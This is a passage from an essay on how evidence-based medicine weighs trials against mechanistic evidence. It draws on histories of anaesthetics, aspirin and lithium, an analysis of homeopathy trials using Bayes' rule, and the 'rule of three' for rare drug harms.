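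Masks are an intermediate case. Aerosol physics, which is independent of the trials, predicts fewer viral infections among staff who wear respirators all day. The 2013 trial found a difference in that direction (2.2% against 3.3%), but it wasn't statistically significant. Ratnayake thinks the investigators were unlucky. They may have been, but defenders of any treatment can say the same about a nonsignificant result, and only a larger trial would settle whether they were.

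Greenhalgh also wants reviewers to examine the mechanisms of bias, such as patients not taking a treatment or researchers misclassifying who received it, because each has a direction and a size. This makes it harder to explain away a result, if reviewers look for biases that would exaggerate a benefit as well as biases that would hide it. For example, health workers can catch infections at home, which would hide a real benefit of respirators. But Ratnayake points out that wearing a respirator all day might also make them more careful outside work, which would exaggerate the benefit.

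### Choosing between rival mechanisms

All of this requires a way to tell good accounts of a mechanism from bad ones. Greenhalgh complains that EBM has elaborate tools for judging evidence of association and that "nothing comparable exists for mechanism". Illari and Russo's tables record whether researchers propose a mechanism, whether the literature they cite supports it, and whether different studies used comparable measures. The tables flag problems for a panel of experts to consider but don't assign scores. Greenhalgh approves of leaving the judgement to experts, but she worries that the tables provide no way to choose between two accounts that look equally plausible, so Howick's warning about plausible stories remains largely unanswered.

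Parkkinen and colleagues had already published a procedure for grading mechanistic studies, so "nothing comparable" is too strong. A panel could use it to rate the evidence that a virus spreads by aerosols and the evidence that it spreads by droplets, then compare the two. But the grades won't always settle which account is right, particularly when both have some support. A more detailed tool wouldn't necessarily produce agreement either. In *Synthesis challenges in complex evidence*, Greenhalgh, Ratnayake and colleagues (2026) examined 66 systematic reviews of masks that had reached seemingly opposing conclusions, and found that existing risk-of-bias tools gave unreliable results when review teams lacked the relevant expertise. Teams without that expertise might do no better with a checklist for mechanisms.

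In the mask project with Williamson, the team plans to use Bayesian methods to calculate how confident one should be that an intervention works, given both mechanistic and difference-making evidence, and to identify which further study would help most. They would still need starting probabilities. For vitamin D, these would include the probability that supplements help only people below a threshold, which is what the experts disagree about.

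## Treatments adopted before anyone knew how they worked

In his 2011 article, Howick gives aspirin, general anaesthetics and deep brain stimulation as counterexamples to the Russo-Williamson thesis. Lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, may be a better example than any of these, because its main benefit is hard to see in a single patient and researchers still can't say how it works.

### General anaesthetics and the olive oil rule

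In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston, who then lay quietly while a surgeon operated on his neck. Surgeons in London were using ether by the end of the year, though nobody had run a trial. Assistants had often had to hold patients down during surgery, but patients given ether lay still, felt little or nothing, and woke soon after they stopped inhaling it.

The risks were much less obvious. In January 1848, 15-year-old Hannah Greener died within minutes of inhaling chloroform, a newer anaesthetic, for an operation to remove a toenail. A surgeon could do many operations without seeing such a death. Surgeons could therefore learn from experience that anaesthetics stopped pain, but could not reliably judge how often they killed.

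Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the smaller the dose that works. Anaesthetists now express that dose as the *minimum alveolar concentration* (MAC), the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients don't move when a surgeon cuts them. The usual measure of solubility is the *oil/gas coefficient*, which is the drug's concentration in oil divided by its concentration in the gas above the oil once the two have settled. *Towards Quantum-Chemical Modeling of the Activity of Anesthetic Compounds* gives the rule as a relation between the logarithms of potency and solubility. In its simplest form, it is

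MAC × oil/gas coefficient ≈ constant

Rounded textbook values, which differ a little from book to book, show how well this works.

| Anaesthetic | MAC (% of one atmosphere) | Oil/gas coefficient | Product, with MAC as a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halothane | 0.75 | 224 | 1.7 |
| Isoflurane | 1.2 | 91 | 1.1 |
| Sevoflurane | 2.0 | 47 | 0.9 |
| Desflurane | 6.0 | 19 | 1.1 |
| Nitrous oxide | 104 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

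Nitrous oxide has a MAC above 100% because even the pure gas is too weak at normal pressure. The effective doses differ by a factor of about 140, but the products, which measure how much of the drug has dissolved in the oil at the effective dose, differ by less than a factor of two. This suggested that any substance, whatever its chemistry, causes anaesthesia once enough of it has dissolved in the fatty membranes of nerve cells.

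Later findings counted against this explanation. *The Molecular Mechanisms of Anesthetic Action* describes work by Koblin and Eger, who found compounds that dissolve well enough in oil to be anaesthetics but don't stop patients from moving, and others that are much weaker than the rule predicts. Some anaesthetics also come in two mirror-image forms that dissolve about equally well in oil. According to *Inhaled Anesthetics*, one form of isoflurane acts more strongly than the other on two proteins in nerve cells, the GABA and NMDA receptors. This suggests that the drug fits into a protein, though the difference is smaller in living animals than in laboratory preparations. The same review notes that solvents other than olive oil give similar correlations. The rule was never specific to membranes, since a greasy pocket inside a protein would attract the same drugs.

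Most researchers now favour proteins as the target, particularly the receptors and channels that control how easily nerve cells fire. But membranes may still be involved. *Developments in the Study of Inert Gas Biological Effects* describes evidence that chloroform and isoflurane activate a potassium channel called TREK-1 by displacing an enzyme in the membrane. It is also unclear why the old correlation would hold across anaesthetics if each acts on its own mixture of proteins. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* uses the correlation to argue for a single target, the microtubules that form part of a cell's skeleton, but that theory is highly contested. Nobody has shown how a drug's action on any of these targets causes a loss of consciousness.

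### Aspirin before and after 1971

In 1763 the English clergyman Edward Stone reported that powdered willow bark had reduced fever in about 50 people, though he had no comparison group. He had tried it partly because willows grow in damp places, where fevers were common, and he believed remedies are often found near the causes of disease. In 1897 Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, made a pure sample of acetylsalicylic acid, a compound related to one in the bark. His colleague Heinrich Dreser found that it reduced fever, pain and inflammation in animals, and Bayer began selling it as aspirin in 1899, as *Novel Applications of NSAIDs* recounts.

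For the next 70 years people took aspirin without knowing how it worked. Chemists still developed similar drugs, using aspirin's characteristic set of effects as a model. *From NSAIDs to Glucocorticoids and Beyond* credits this approach with phenylbutazone in the 1940s and indomethacin in the 1960s.

In 1971 John Vane showed that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. This explained aspirin's known uses, but it mattered more for a new one, preventing clots. Researchers had noticed in the late 1960s that aspirin made people bleed for slightly longer, and they regarded it as a weak drug against platelets, the blood cells that start clots. *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* describes the later finding that aspirin also blocks prostaglandin production in platelets, which stops them from making thromboxane,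 a substance that makes them clump together. Philip Majerus and his colleagues then found that aspirin permanently attaches part of itself to the enzyme involved. Platelets can't replace the enzyme, so a small daily dose is enough to disable them.

Doctors now give 75 to 81 mg of aspirin a day to prevent heart attacks and strokes, much less than people take for a headache. *Aspirin*, a 2011 review, reports that in patients who already have cardiovascular disease, drugs of this type reduce non-fatal heart attacks and strokes by 25 to 30% and deaths from vascular disease by about 15%. If 100 of 1,000 such patients would otherwise die of vascular disease, a 15% reduction leaves 85 deaths, a difference too small for a doctor to notice on the ward. People can form an opinion about whether a tablet helps their headaches, but it took large trials to show that aspirin prevents deaths. Knowledge of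 the mechanism helped researchers decide which dose to test.

### How lithium entered psychiatry

Nineteenth-century doctors blamed uric acid for nearly every illness, including mania, and gave lithium for many of them because it dissolves uric acid in a test tube. The Danish physician Carl Lange used lithium for recurrent depression in 1886. Fountoulakis (2025) explains in *The Rise of a Legend* that the theory was wrong and that swallowed lithium doesn't clear uric acid from the body. Psychiatrists had abandoned the drug by the early 20th century.

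The Australian psychiatrist John Cade came back to lithium through a different mistake. He suspected that people with mania had too much of some toxic substance in their bodies, so he injected their urine into guinea pigs. He also wanted to test uric acid, but it hardly dissolves in water, so he used its most soluble salt, lithium urate. The lithium seemed to protect the animals. It also made them lethargic, probably because it was poisoning them. Cade admitted in his 1949 report that it seemed "a long distance from lethargy in guinea pigs to the excitement of psychotics" (quoted in Schioldann, *History of the Introduction of Lithium into Medicine and Psychiatry*).

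He nevertheless gave lithium to ten patients with mania and reported striking improvements. He had no control group, and according to *British contributions to the therapeutic use of John Cade's lithium*, two of the ten responded only partially and temporarily. The first patient, known as WB, had spent five years in hospital with continuous mania. He recovered on lithium and went home, relapsed after he stopped taking it, and recovered again within two weeks of restarting. He died of lithium poisoning in May 1950, and Cade stopped treating patients with the drug.

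Edward Trautner and Charles Noack, in Melbourne, made lithium safer by measuring its level in patients' blood with a flame photometer, which identifies metals by the colour of light they give off. They treated about 100 patients without a death. Their work and Cade's led the Danish researcher Mogens Schou to set up one of the first randomised trials in psychiatry, which Schou, Juel-Nielsen and colleagues (1954) reported in *The Treatment of Manic Psychoses by the Administration of Lithium Salts*. They gave lithium openly to some of their 38 patients with mania and switched the others between lithium and placebo every two weeks, in an order Schou decided by throwing dice.

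Lees reports in *Lithium* that 14 patients clearly improved, 18 possibly improved and six didn't. Mania returned promptly in all the responders when they stopped the drug. Much later, Schou wrote in *My journey with lithium* that the trial "fully confirmed" lithium's effect on mania. That is too strong, since the investigators had randomised only some of the patients and could not be sure that lithium had helped the 18 who possibly improved.

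### The dispute over preventing relapses

Schou and the psychiatrist Poul Christian Baastrup then made the more surprising claim that people who kept taking lithium had fewer episodes of both mania and depression. In 1967 they published a study of 88 patients who had suffered frequent episodes. Over six and a half years, the rate of new episodes fell by 87% once patients started the drug. The study had no placebo group, and everyone knew who was taking lithium.

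In 1968 Barry Blackwell and Michael Shepherd, from the Maudsley Hospital in London, attacked the study for these and other reasons. Malcolm Lader added that the investigators had chosen patients during a bad run, so one would expect fewer episodes afterwards even without treatment (regression to the mean). Some critics also suggested that Schou was biased because lithium had ended his brother's yearly depressions. Fountoulakis thinks the Maudsley group's criticisms of the method were probably right at the time, though later research confirmed Schou's view of lithium.

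Schou and Baastrup believed that lithium worked, and many of their patients had attempted suicide before taking it, so they hesitated to give anyone a placebo. They eventually settled on a design in which they randomly assigned patients who had been on lithium for at least a year to continue it or be switched to placebo without their knowledge. The patients didn't know that they were in a trial, which would be unacceptable today. Anyone who relapsed went straight back to lithium, and the investigators stopped the trial as soon as the difference was statistically significant.

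The trial lasted less than six months. Among patients who had only had depressive episodes, 9 of 17 relapsed on placebo and none of 17 on lithium. Among those with bipolar disorder, 12 of 22 relapsed on placebo and none of 28 on lithium. If lithium had made no difference, the chance of all 12 relapses in the bipolar group occurring on placebo would have been about 1 in 190,000, ignoring the rule for stopping early.

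Schou and Baastrup also checked whether stopping lithium suddenly had itself caused the relapses, and found that relapses were no more common in the first month after the switch than in the following months. They then compared the rate of first relapses, which was 14% a month before patients started lithium, under 2% while they took it, and 16% after they stopped. Regression to the mean can't easily explain this pattern, because an illness that had eased by itself should have stayed milder after patients stopped the drug.

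A more serious limitation is that everyone in the trial had already taken lithium for a year. People who couldn't tolerate it or didn't benefit would mostly have dropped out before then. The trial showed that stopping lithium harmed patients who were doing well on it, but this doesn't quite show that a new patient should start. By the mid-1970s, though, Schou's *Current status of lithium therapy in affective disorders* listed eight double-blind trials, and in every one fewer patients relapsed on lithium than on placebo.

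Paul Grof and Jules Angst, who worked with Schou on a replication, call Blackwell's objections incorrect in their published comments, but say the objections did psychiatry an "invaluable service" by forcing the randomised trial. Calling the objections incorrect is odd, because the 1967 study had no safeguard against the errors Blackwell described.

Recent results are less dramatic than those of 1970. In the BALANCE trial, which compared lithium with the epilepsy drug valproate, 41% of patients on lithium and 31% on valproate had no new episode. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, considers this difference barely significant and too small to matter more than side effects. He also cites a 12-month trial in which lithium was no better than placebo on most measures. He accepts that lithium works but disputes that it works better than other drugs.

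The evidence that lithium reduces suicide is weaker than its reputation suggests. Schou cites observational studies in which suicides and suicide attempts were 10 to 15 times less frequent among patients taking lithium than among those who weren't. But patients who keep taking a drug that requires regular blood tests may differ in many ways from patients who don't. A US trial randomly assigned 519 recently suicidal veterans with depression or bipolar disorder to lithium or placebo, added to their usual care. The investigators stopped the trial early because lithium wasn't helping. About a quarter of each group had attempted suicide or had a related emergency. Too few people died for the trial to show whether lithium prevents deaths.

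### Three theories of how lithium works

Belmaker has worked on lithium's biochemistry since the 1980s, and he concludes that its mechanism is still unknown. He reviews three main theories.

- **Cyclic AMP.** Lithium weakens a chemical signal inside cells that depends on this molecule. In the laboratory, the effect on one step of the signal varied with the amount of magnesium present, so its relevance to patients is unclear.
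- **Inositol.** Lithium blocks an enzyme that cells use to recycle inositol, which they need for internal signalling. Overactive nerve cells should run short first, which would explain why the drug affects mania more than normal moods. But ebselen, another drug that blocks the enzyme and lowers inositol in the brain, did not reproduce lithium's effects in important animal tests.
- **GSK-3.** Lithium also inhibits this enzyme, which has many functions in cells. Valproate does too, which at first seemed to support the theory.

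Lees gives the usual target for lithium in patients' blood as 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles per litre. The inhibition constant for the inositol enzyme, a measure of how much lithium it takes to block the enzyme, is 0.8, well within that range. For GSK-3 the constant is about 2.1, more than twice the upper limit, so Belmaker wonders whether lithium's effect on GSK-3 has more to do with poisoning than with treatment.

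The ebselen result counts against the inositol theory but doesn't refute it, because nobody knows how well behavioural tests in rodents represent mania. Belmaker lists two possible reasons, among others, why the search has failed: the experimental models are inadequate, and bipolar disorder may be several diseases. He also points out that each generation of researchers has found that lithium affects whatever system was then in fashion, from brain chemicals in the 1960s to genes in the 1990s. Because lithium affects so much, finding one more effect is weak evidence that it is the one that helps patients.

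Because researchers don't know how lithium works, doctors have no laboratory test to predict who will respond to it, and chemists don't know which of its effects a safer substitute would have to copy.

### What doctors relied on instead

Doctors using anaesthetics could mostly rely on what they saw. The effect begins within minutes, deepens with the dose and wears off when the patient stops inhaling the drug, so an anaesthetist can adjust the dose during the operation. Deep brain stimulation is similar, because a doctor can switch the electrodes off and watch the tremor return.

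That approach works to some extent for lithium in acute mania. WB's relapse and recovery were informative, especially since they came after five years of continuous illness. The approach doesn't work for prevention, because nobody can observe a prevented episode. To test prevention, researchers had to follow comparable groups for months and count relapses.

Lithium also required close attention to the dose, because an effective dose is not far below a toxic one. Early blood tests were only a rough guide, and the 1954 investigators thought the tests couldn't replace careful observation of the patient. Better instruments later made the tests more precise. Some harms emerge only over years, including the kidney damage and the effects on the thyroid and parathyroid glands that Belmaker mentions, so a short trial can't settle whether long treatment is safe.

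Doctors did have some mechanistic knowledge of lithium. Schou and his colleague Klaus Thomsen studied how the kidneys remove it from the blood, and used their findings to work out ways to prevent poisoning. Doctors thus knew a fair amount about how lithium enters and leaves the body, but not what it does in the brain to steady a patient's mood.

### Whether these drugs refute the thesis

In reply to Howick's examples, Williamson says that aspirin and anaesthesia were arguably established before anyone tested them in a systematic comparative study, so they don't show that such studies are enough. He adds that good trials can themselves show that some mechanism exists.

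He is right that no trial established anaesthesia, but it fits neither of his arguments. Surgeons in 1846 had neither the good clinical studies that one argument requires nor the established mechanism that he relies on for parachutes and the artificial lung. He would need a third argument, that the effect was too large, fast and repeatable to be due to chance or confounding. That argument is sound, and it implies that a mechanism exists. But the mechanism would be inferred from the observations, so it couldn't be a reason to believe them, and anaesthesia therefore doesn't support a demand for separate mechanistic evidence. It doesn't show that trials are necessary either, but Howick doesn't claim that they are.

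Williamson's first reply is less convincing for aspirin. Long experience may have been enough to show that aspirin reduces fever, which a thermometer can measure, but headaches pass without treatment. Howick points out that doctors also had long experience of patients recovering after bloodletting. If ordinary use could establish that aspirin relieves headaches, Williamson must be applying a weaker standard here than he does elsewhere. He would do better to say that later controlled studies established the effect, and rely on his second reply. Aspirin's use against heart attacks is not a counterexample, because researchers had evidence of both the benefit and the mechanism.

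Lithium is the hardest case for Williamson. The theories that led doctors to try it were false, the current ones are unproven, and the argument over whether it prevented relapses was about control groups and observer bias. A follower of Williamson reviewing the evidence in 1968 would have found a correlation that critics had good reason to question and no mechanism to support it. She would have asked for a better trial, as Blackwell and Shepherd did.

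The second reply still protects the thesis. Lithium plainly reaches the brain, since an overdose can cause tremor, seizures and coma, and by the mid-1970s the trials left little doubt that it also prevented relapses. Anyone who accepted those results had already met Williamson's requirement, because nothing in chemistry or physiology gave reason to doubt that a swallowed metal salt could affect mood.

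## Positive trials of treatments with no possible mechanism

Unlike lithium, most homeopathic remedies conflict with basic chemistry, yet some have done better than placebo in randomised trials. People who think good trials are enough to show that a treatment works have to explain what is wrong with these trials. Those who also require a mechanism must say how we can tell when there isn't one.

### What a 30C remedy contains

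The physician Samuel Hahnemann introduced homeopathy in 1796. As *Working with patients' treatment expectations* explains, he believed a substance that causes certain symptoms in healthy people can cure similar symptoms in the sick, so a typical remedy for insomnia is based on caffeine. He also believed that diluting and shaking a remedy made it stronger.

On the scale that homeopaths call C, the manufacturer mixes one part of the substance with 99 parts of water or alcohol, shakes the mixture, and then dilutes one part of it in the same way. Each step divides the concentration by 100, so 30 steps divide it by 100³⁰, or 10⁶⁰. Suppose the first litre contains one mole of the substance, which is about 6 × 10²³ molecules. A litre of the 30C product will contain, on average,

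6 × 10²³ ÷ 10⁶⁰ = 6 × 10⁻³⁷ molecules

A patient would have to drink more than a trillion times the volume of the Earth to expect to swallow a single molecule. The expected number of molecules per litre is already below one at 12C.

Some products sold as homeopathic are much less dilute. In 2009 the FDA warned people to stop using certain Zicam nasal gels, which contained enough zinc to be a suspected cause of loss of smell. The argument from dilution doesn't apply to such products, although the main reviews of homeopathy pool them with highly dilute ones.

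### What the trials found

In 1997 Klaus Linde and colleagues pooled 89 placebo-controlled trials and concluded that homeopathy's effects could not all be placebo effects, though they found too little evidence for any single condition. Two years later they reanalysed the data, found smaller effects in the better trials, and acknowledged that their first estimate was probably too high. In 2000 Michel Cucherat and colleagues combined 16 trials and found a highly significant result, but it lost significance as they removed the weaker trials.

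Aijing Shang and colleagues (2005) matched 110 homeopathy trials with 110 trials of conventional medicine. In both sets, small and poorly conducted trials showed larger benefits. When Shang's team looked only at the large, higher-quality trials, conventional treatments still had a clear benefit and homeopathy did not. Rainer Lüdtke and Lex Rutten objected that homeopathy had a barely significant benefit across all 21 higher-quality trials, whatever their size. The null result among the large ones depended heavily on one trial, which tested whether a remedy prevented muscle soreness in 400 long-distance runners.

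Homeopaths choose a remedy to suit each patient's whole set of symptoms, so *Dissemination of evidence-based homeopathy before Brazilian medical institutions* also dismisses trials that gave everyone the same one. Robert Mathie, who worked for the British Homeopathic Association, led separate reviews of the two approaches. The first, *Randomised placebo-controlled trials of individualised homeopathic treatment* (2014), rated 29 of 32 trials at unclear or high risk of bias. The combined result of the other three favoured homeopathy, but the reviewers thought three trials were too few to settle the matter. In *Randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials of non-individualised homeopathic treatment* (2017), Mathie's team again found only three reliable trials, and their combined result was not significant.

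In the table, odds ratios above 1 and standardised differences above 0 favour homeopathy. An odds ratio of 1.5 means the odds of a good outcome were 1.5 times as high with homeopathy as with placebo. A standardised difference of 0.33 is a third of a standard deviation. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Review | Trials pooled | Overall result | Result in the best trials |
|---|---|---|---|
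| Linde, 1997 | 89 | Odds ratio 2.45 (2.05 to 2.93) | 26 trials: 1.66 (1.33 to 2.08) |
| Cucherat, 2000 | 16 | P = 0.00004 | P = 0.08 |
| Shang, 2005 | 110 | Larger benefits in small and weak trials | 8 large trials: odds ratio 1.14 (0.84 to 1.54) |
| Mathie, individualised, 2014 | 22 | Odds ratio 1.53 (1.22 to 1.91) | 3 trials: 1.98 (1.16 to 3.38) |
| Mathie, non-individualised, 2017 | 54 | Standardised difference 0.33 (0.21 to 0.44) | 3 trials: 0.18 (−0.09 to 0.46) |

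Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council was more sceptical. In 2015 it assessed 57 systematic reviews covering 68 conditions and found no reliable evidence that homeopathy works for any of them. Critics complained that it didn't count any trial with fewer than 150 participants as reliable, a rule that excludes most homeopathy trials.

### Trials that nobody published or registered

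Reviewers can pool only the trials they can find. Gartlehner, Emprechtinger and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the magnitude of reporting bias in trials of homeopathy*, followed up 90 homeopathy trials listed in public registries and found that 38% had never been published. They also found that 53% of 193 randomised trials published since 2002 had not been registered, so nobody could check what the investigators had planned to measure. In a quarter of the trials that were both registered and published, the main outcome or the time of measuring it had changed.

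In *Assessing the magnitude of reporting bias in trials of homeopathy*, Gartlehner and colleagues then reanalysed 19 of the trials from Mathie's 2017 review. The standardised difference was 0.53 in the 13 unregistered trials and 0.14, which was not significant, in the six registered ones. Several homeopaths pointed out in online replies that the gap between the two groups was not itself significant. Mathie added that the lower figure was no surprise, because his three reliable trials were all among the six registered ones.

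Other replies claimed that conventional medicine is no better. One noted that 62% of registered homeopathy trials are published, while only half of conventional trials report results within 12 months. That comparison is unfair because Gartlehner's team had allowed the homeopathy trials at least two years. The general complaint is still fair, since Shang's funnel plots, which show each trial's result against its size, suggested that small unfavourable trials were missing from conventional medicine too. Discover's *Are We All Homeopaths Now?* uses this point to criticise conventional medicine.

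In *Homeopathy can offer empirical insights on treatment effects in a null field*, Sigurdson, Sainani and Ioannidis (2023) assumed that homeopathic remedies do nothing, so any apparent benefit would measure bias. In 50 randomised placebo-controlled trials, the average standardised difference was 0.36, and 17 trials significantly favoured homeopathy. Half of the trials contained statistical errors, such as comparing patients with their own condition at the start instead of with the placebo group. Sigurdson and colleagues had corrected the errors that affected their estimates, so those can't explain the 17 significant results.

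Selective publication might explain the positive trials. Edgar Erdfelder and colleagues fitted a model with two unknowns, the true effect of homeopathy and the share of results that researchers publish only if they are significant. According to the University of Marburg's *New publication about null effects* (2024), the estimated true effect fell to virtually nothing. This is better evidence against homeopathy than Sigurdson's figures, because Sigurdson's team assumed that the remedies do nothing, whereas Erdfelder's model could have produced a positive estimate. The result still depends on the model's assumptions about how researchers decide what to publish.

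A positive trial without a placebo group would not do much to support homeopathy either. Investigators in Telangana, India, compared homeopathy with conventional care in children under two, and a journal later retracted their paper. In a reply hosted by AusDoc (2026), they contest the retraction and explain that they evaluated homeopathy as a "therapeutic system", with conventional medicine as a back-up. Even if the trial was sound, any benefit could have come from other parts of the care, such as longer consultations or fewer unnecessary drugs.

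### What Leibovici's prayer trial was for

In Leonard Leibovici's randomized trial, patients had had shorter hospital stays and shorter fevers if someone prayed for them years later. The trial had more participants than almost any homeopathy trial. In *Effects of remote, retroactive intercessory prayer on outcomes*, Leibovici (2001) concluded, with no sign of joking, that doctors should consider using such prayer.

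Leibovici did not mean his trial of retroactive prayer seriously. *The Ethics of Joke Science* (Neuroskeptic, 2014) quotes his later explanation that he wanted to know whether readers would believe a study that "looks methodologically correct" but tests something outside their model of the physical world. He thought nobody should test prayer in controlled trials. But he had actually done the experiment and reported it accurately. Maryam Ronagh and Lawrence Souder traced the paper's later citations and found that very few of the people citing it had recognised the irony.

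Some readers looked for a flaw in the statistics. In *Effect of retroactive intercessory prayer*, a set of letters to the journal, Thornett, Hettiaratchy and Hemsley (2002) noted, as Howick did, that the typical stay hardly differed between the groups, and two of them suspected that a few very long stays in the control group had produced the result. These are fair reasons for caution, but doctors accept plenty of trials with the same weaknesses. Chance could also explain the result without any flaw, because about one in every 100 sound comparisons of a useless treatment with nothing will give a P value of 0.01 or lower. Leibovici's readers rejected his result mainly because they knew that prayer can't shorten a fever that ended years ago.

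Williamson lists three ways to justify such a rejection. One can argue that the trials as a whole have mixed results, that the treatment was extremely unlikely to work in the first place, or that established science rules out a mechanism. He thinks the first argument fails for some individual remedies, because every trial of them has been positive. That may be true, but two positive trials are weak evidence for a remedy when an unknown number of others are unpublished, particularly if someone picked the remedy from hundreds *because* its trials were positive.

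### Starting from a very low probability

Bayes' rule shows how far a positive trial should change someone's mind. Maziarz and Stencel used it to find the chance that a positive result is false. With the same symbols, the chance that the treatment works is

P(works | positive) = π(1 − β) / [π(1 − β) + α(1 − π)]

Take a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (1 − β) and a 5% false-positive rate (α). Suppose researchers test 1,000 treatments once each and 250 of them work (π = 0.25). The trials will detect 200 of the working treatments and give false positives for about 38 of the 750 useless ones, so a treatment with a positive trial has an 84% chance of working. Now suppose only one of the 1,000 works. About 50 useless treatments will have positive trials, so a treatment with a positive trial has only a 1.6% chance of working.

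Bias makes both figures worse. Suppose flawed methods and selective reporting turn 30% of the results that should have been negative into positive ones. The false-positive rate then rises from 5% to 33.5%, and the chance of a positive result for a treatment that works rises from 80% to 86%. This much bias is realistic for homeopathy if the remedies do nothing, since 34% of the trials in Sigurdson's sample were significantly positive.

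| Probability before any trial | After one unbiased positive trial | After one positive trial with this bias | After three unbiased positive trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 84% | 46% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.26% | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.00026% | 0.4% |

The bias matters more in practice for the ordinary drug, because accounting for it changes the drug from probably effective to slightly less than 50% likely to work. The homeopathic remedy was not credible after one trial even before accounting for the bias.

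The last column shows a problem for sceptics. Someone who gives homeopathy a 1 in 1,000 chance of working should think it probably works after three good positive trials, while someone who gives it one in a million should still be almost sure that it doesn't. Williamson therefore objects that this approach depends on a subjective starting point. Prayer is an even clearer example. In *Praying for others to cure diseases?*, the Danish physician Peter Gøtzsche calls it extremely unlikely that praying can cure other people, partly because a god would have to exist and the prayer would have to reach him. A priest could accept Gøtzsche's reasoning about probability but disagree with all of his numbers.

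The calculation for three trials also assumes that their errors are independent. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that some shared flaw would make trials of a useless remedy come out positive as often as trials of one that works. More positive trials can't help us distinguish that flaw from a real effect. If a remedy had a 1 in 1,000 chance of working before the trials, its probability can never rise above about 9%, however many trials are positive, whereas a drug that started at 1 in 4 can still reach 97%. This is a sensible reason to doubt a run of positive homeopathy trials, but Williamson points out that critics can also dispute the probability of a shared error.

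### No known mechanism, and no possible one

Williamson prefers to reject these results by applying his own thesis, under which strong evidence against a mechanism can override a positive trial. He thinks well-confirmed science provides strong evidence that neither retroactive prayer nor homeopathy has a mechanism by which it could work.

This approach would be dangerous if it let doctors dismiss whatever they couldn't explain. Semmelweis worked at a Vienna hospital with two maternity clinics. In 1846 about 11% of mothers died in the clinic that trained medical students, compared with under 3% in the clinic that trained midwives. The students came to the ward after dissecting corpses, so in May 1847 he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The monthly death rate in their clinic fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June.

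Semmelweis proposed that the students had been carrying particles from the corpses. He couldn't say how the particles caused fever, and many doctors attributed the disease to bad air or other causes. His colleagues had no explanation they found convincing, but they also had no evidence that one was impossible. No well-tested theory implied that hands couldn't carry something harmful, and the smell that stayed on them after a dissection suggested that they could.

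Doctors can also confuse the two when they do know some relevant science. In the early 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren suggested that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, many doctors thought that bacteria couldn't survive in stomach acid. This bacterium makes an enzyme that produces ammonia, which neutralises the surrounding acid. Doctors had good evidence that acid kills most bacteria and wrongly concluded that it kills all of them.

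A useful test is therefore what else would have to be false if the treatment worked. For handwashing, hardly anything else had to be false, and for the ulcer bacterium, it was only one generalisation that had room for exceptions. For a 30C remedy to work, either a substance would have to act on the body while absent, or the liquid would have to keep some trace of it. But the arrangement of molecules in liquid water changes within trillionths of a second. The trace would also have to be of caffeine rather than everything else the water had touched, and it would often have to survive on a sugar pill after the liquid had dried. Retroactive prayer would require effects to come before their causes.

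One reply to Gartlehner's article calls this reasoning "plausibility bias" and says that sceptics rely on calculations with Avogadro's constant while ignoring experiments. Experiments could in principle overturn those calculations. In 1988 Jacques Benveniste's laboratory reported that antibodies still affected blood cells after being diluted until no antibody molecules should have remained, but the effect disappeared when visiting investigators concealed which tubes were which. Later laboratories have had mixed results. This evidence is far too weak to outweigh the chemistry, which people confirm whenever they dilute a drug to a known dose.

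The appeal to mechanisms and the Bayesian appeal work better together than as rivals, which is how Williamson treats them. Nobody can be certain that physics excludes a mechanism, so a sceptic still has to decide how strong a trial would have to be to change her mind. The chemistry gives her a reason she can defend in public for a prior of one in a million or lower, which answers most of the objection that her prior is subjective. It doesn't justify so low a prior for a remedy that contains a measurable amount of zinc.

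### Whether EBM can reject homeopathy from the trials alone

A reviewer who ignored the chemistry could still decline to recommend homeopathy. Most of the trials are small or badly reported, many others are missing from the published record, and better trials tend to show smaller benefits. A health service that pays only for treatments with good evidence could refuse to fund homeopathy on these grounds alone.

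It is much harder to conclude from the trials that homeopathy *doesn't* work. Mathie's three best trials of individualised treatment were positive, and the outcome of Shang's analysis depended on which trials counted as large. In 2023 a review of six meta-analyses, *Efficacy of homoeopathic treatment*, rated the evidence for individualised homeopathy as high quality and the rest as moderate. The reviewers made at least one serious mistake, which was to report Gartlehner's results for registered and unregistered trials the wrong way round. But correcting it would still leave their rating far from most scientists' near-certainty that a 30C remedy doesn't work.

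A reviewer who didn't know that these trials tested homeopathy would probably treat them like trials of a new drug with a modest, uncertain benefit and ask for higher-quality trials, as Mathie's team did in 2017. Leibovici would say that nobody should run those trials, but to agree with him she would need to know the remedy's chemistry. Howick and other supporters of EBM allow mechanistic reasoning to rule out implausible hypotheses, so they can use it here without giving up their view of ordinary drugs. However, GRADE's five grounds for lowering a rating don't include conflict with established science, so a reviewer who follows the list literally has nowhere to record that the remedy contains nothing but water or sugar.

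## Rare harms discovered after a drug is approved

The positive homeopathy trials seemed to show benefits that chemistry rules out. With rare harms, trials more often miss a real effect, because a drug can look safe when too few people have taken it.

Suppose n patients take a drug and none of them has a particular side effect. If each patient's risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% limit on the risk:

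p ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this "rule of three" whenever n is above 30. They take the rule from the statistician James Hanley. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can't rule out a death rate of 3%.

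By the same rule, seeing no cases in 3,000 patients doesn't rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000. If a million people then took the drug, it could harm about 1,000 of them.

Harms that also happen without the drug are harder still to detect, because a few cases among people taking it might have occurred anyway. If a drug doubles the risk of some illness from 1 to 2 in 1,000, investigators would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance level. Few drugs have had trials that large before approval, and pre-approval trials also tend to be short and to leave out the frailest patients.

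### Finding a signal in the reports

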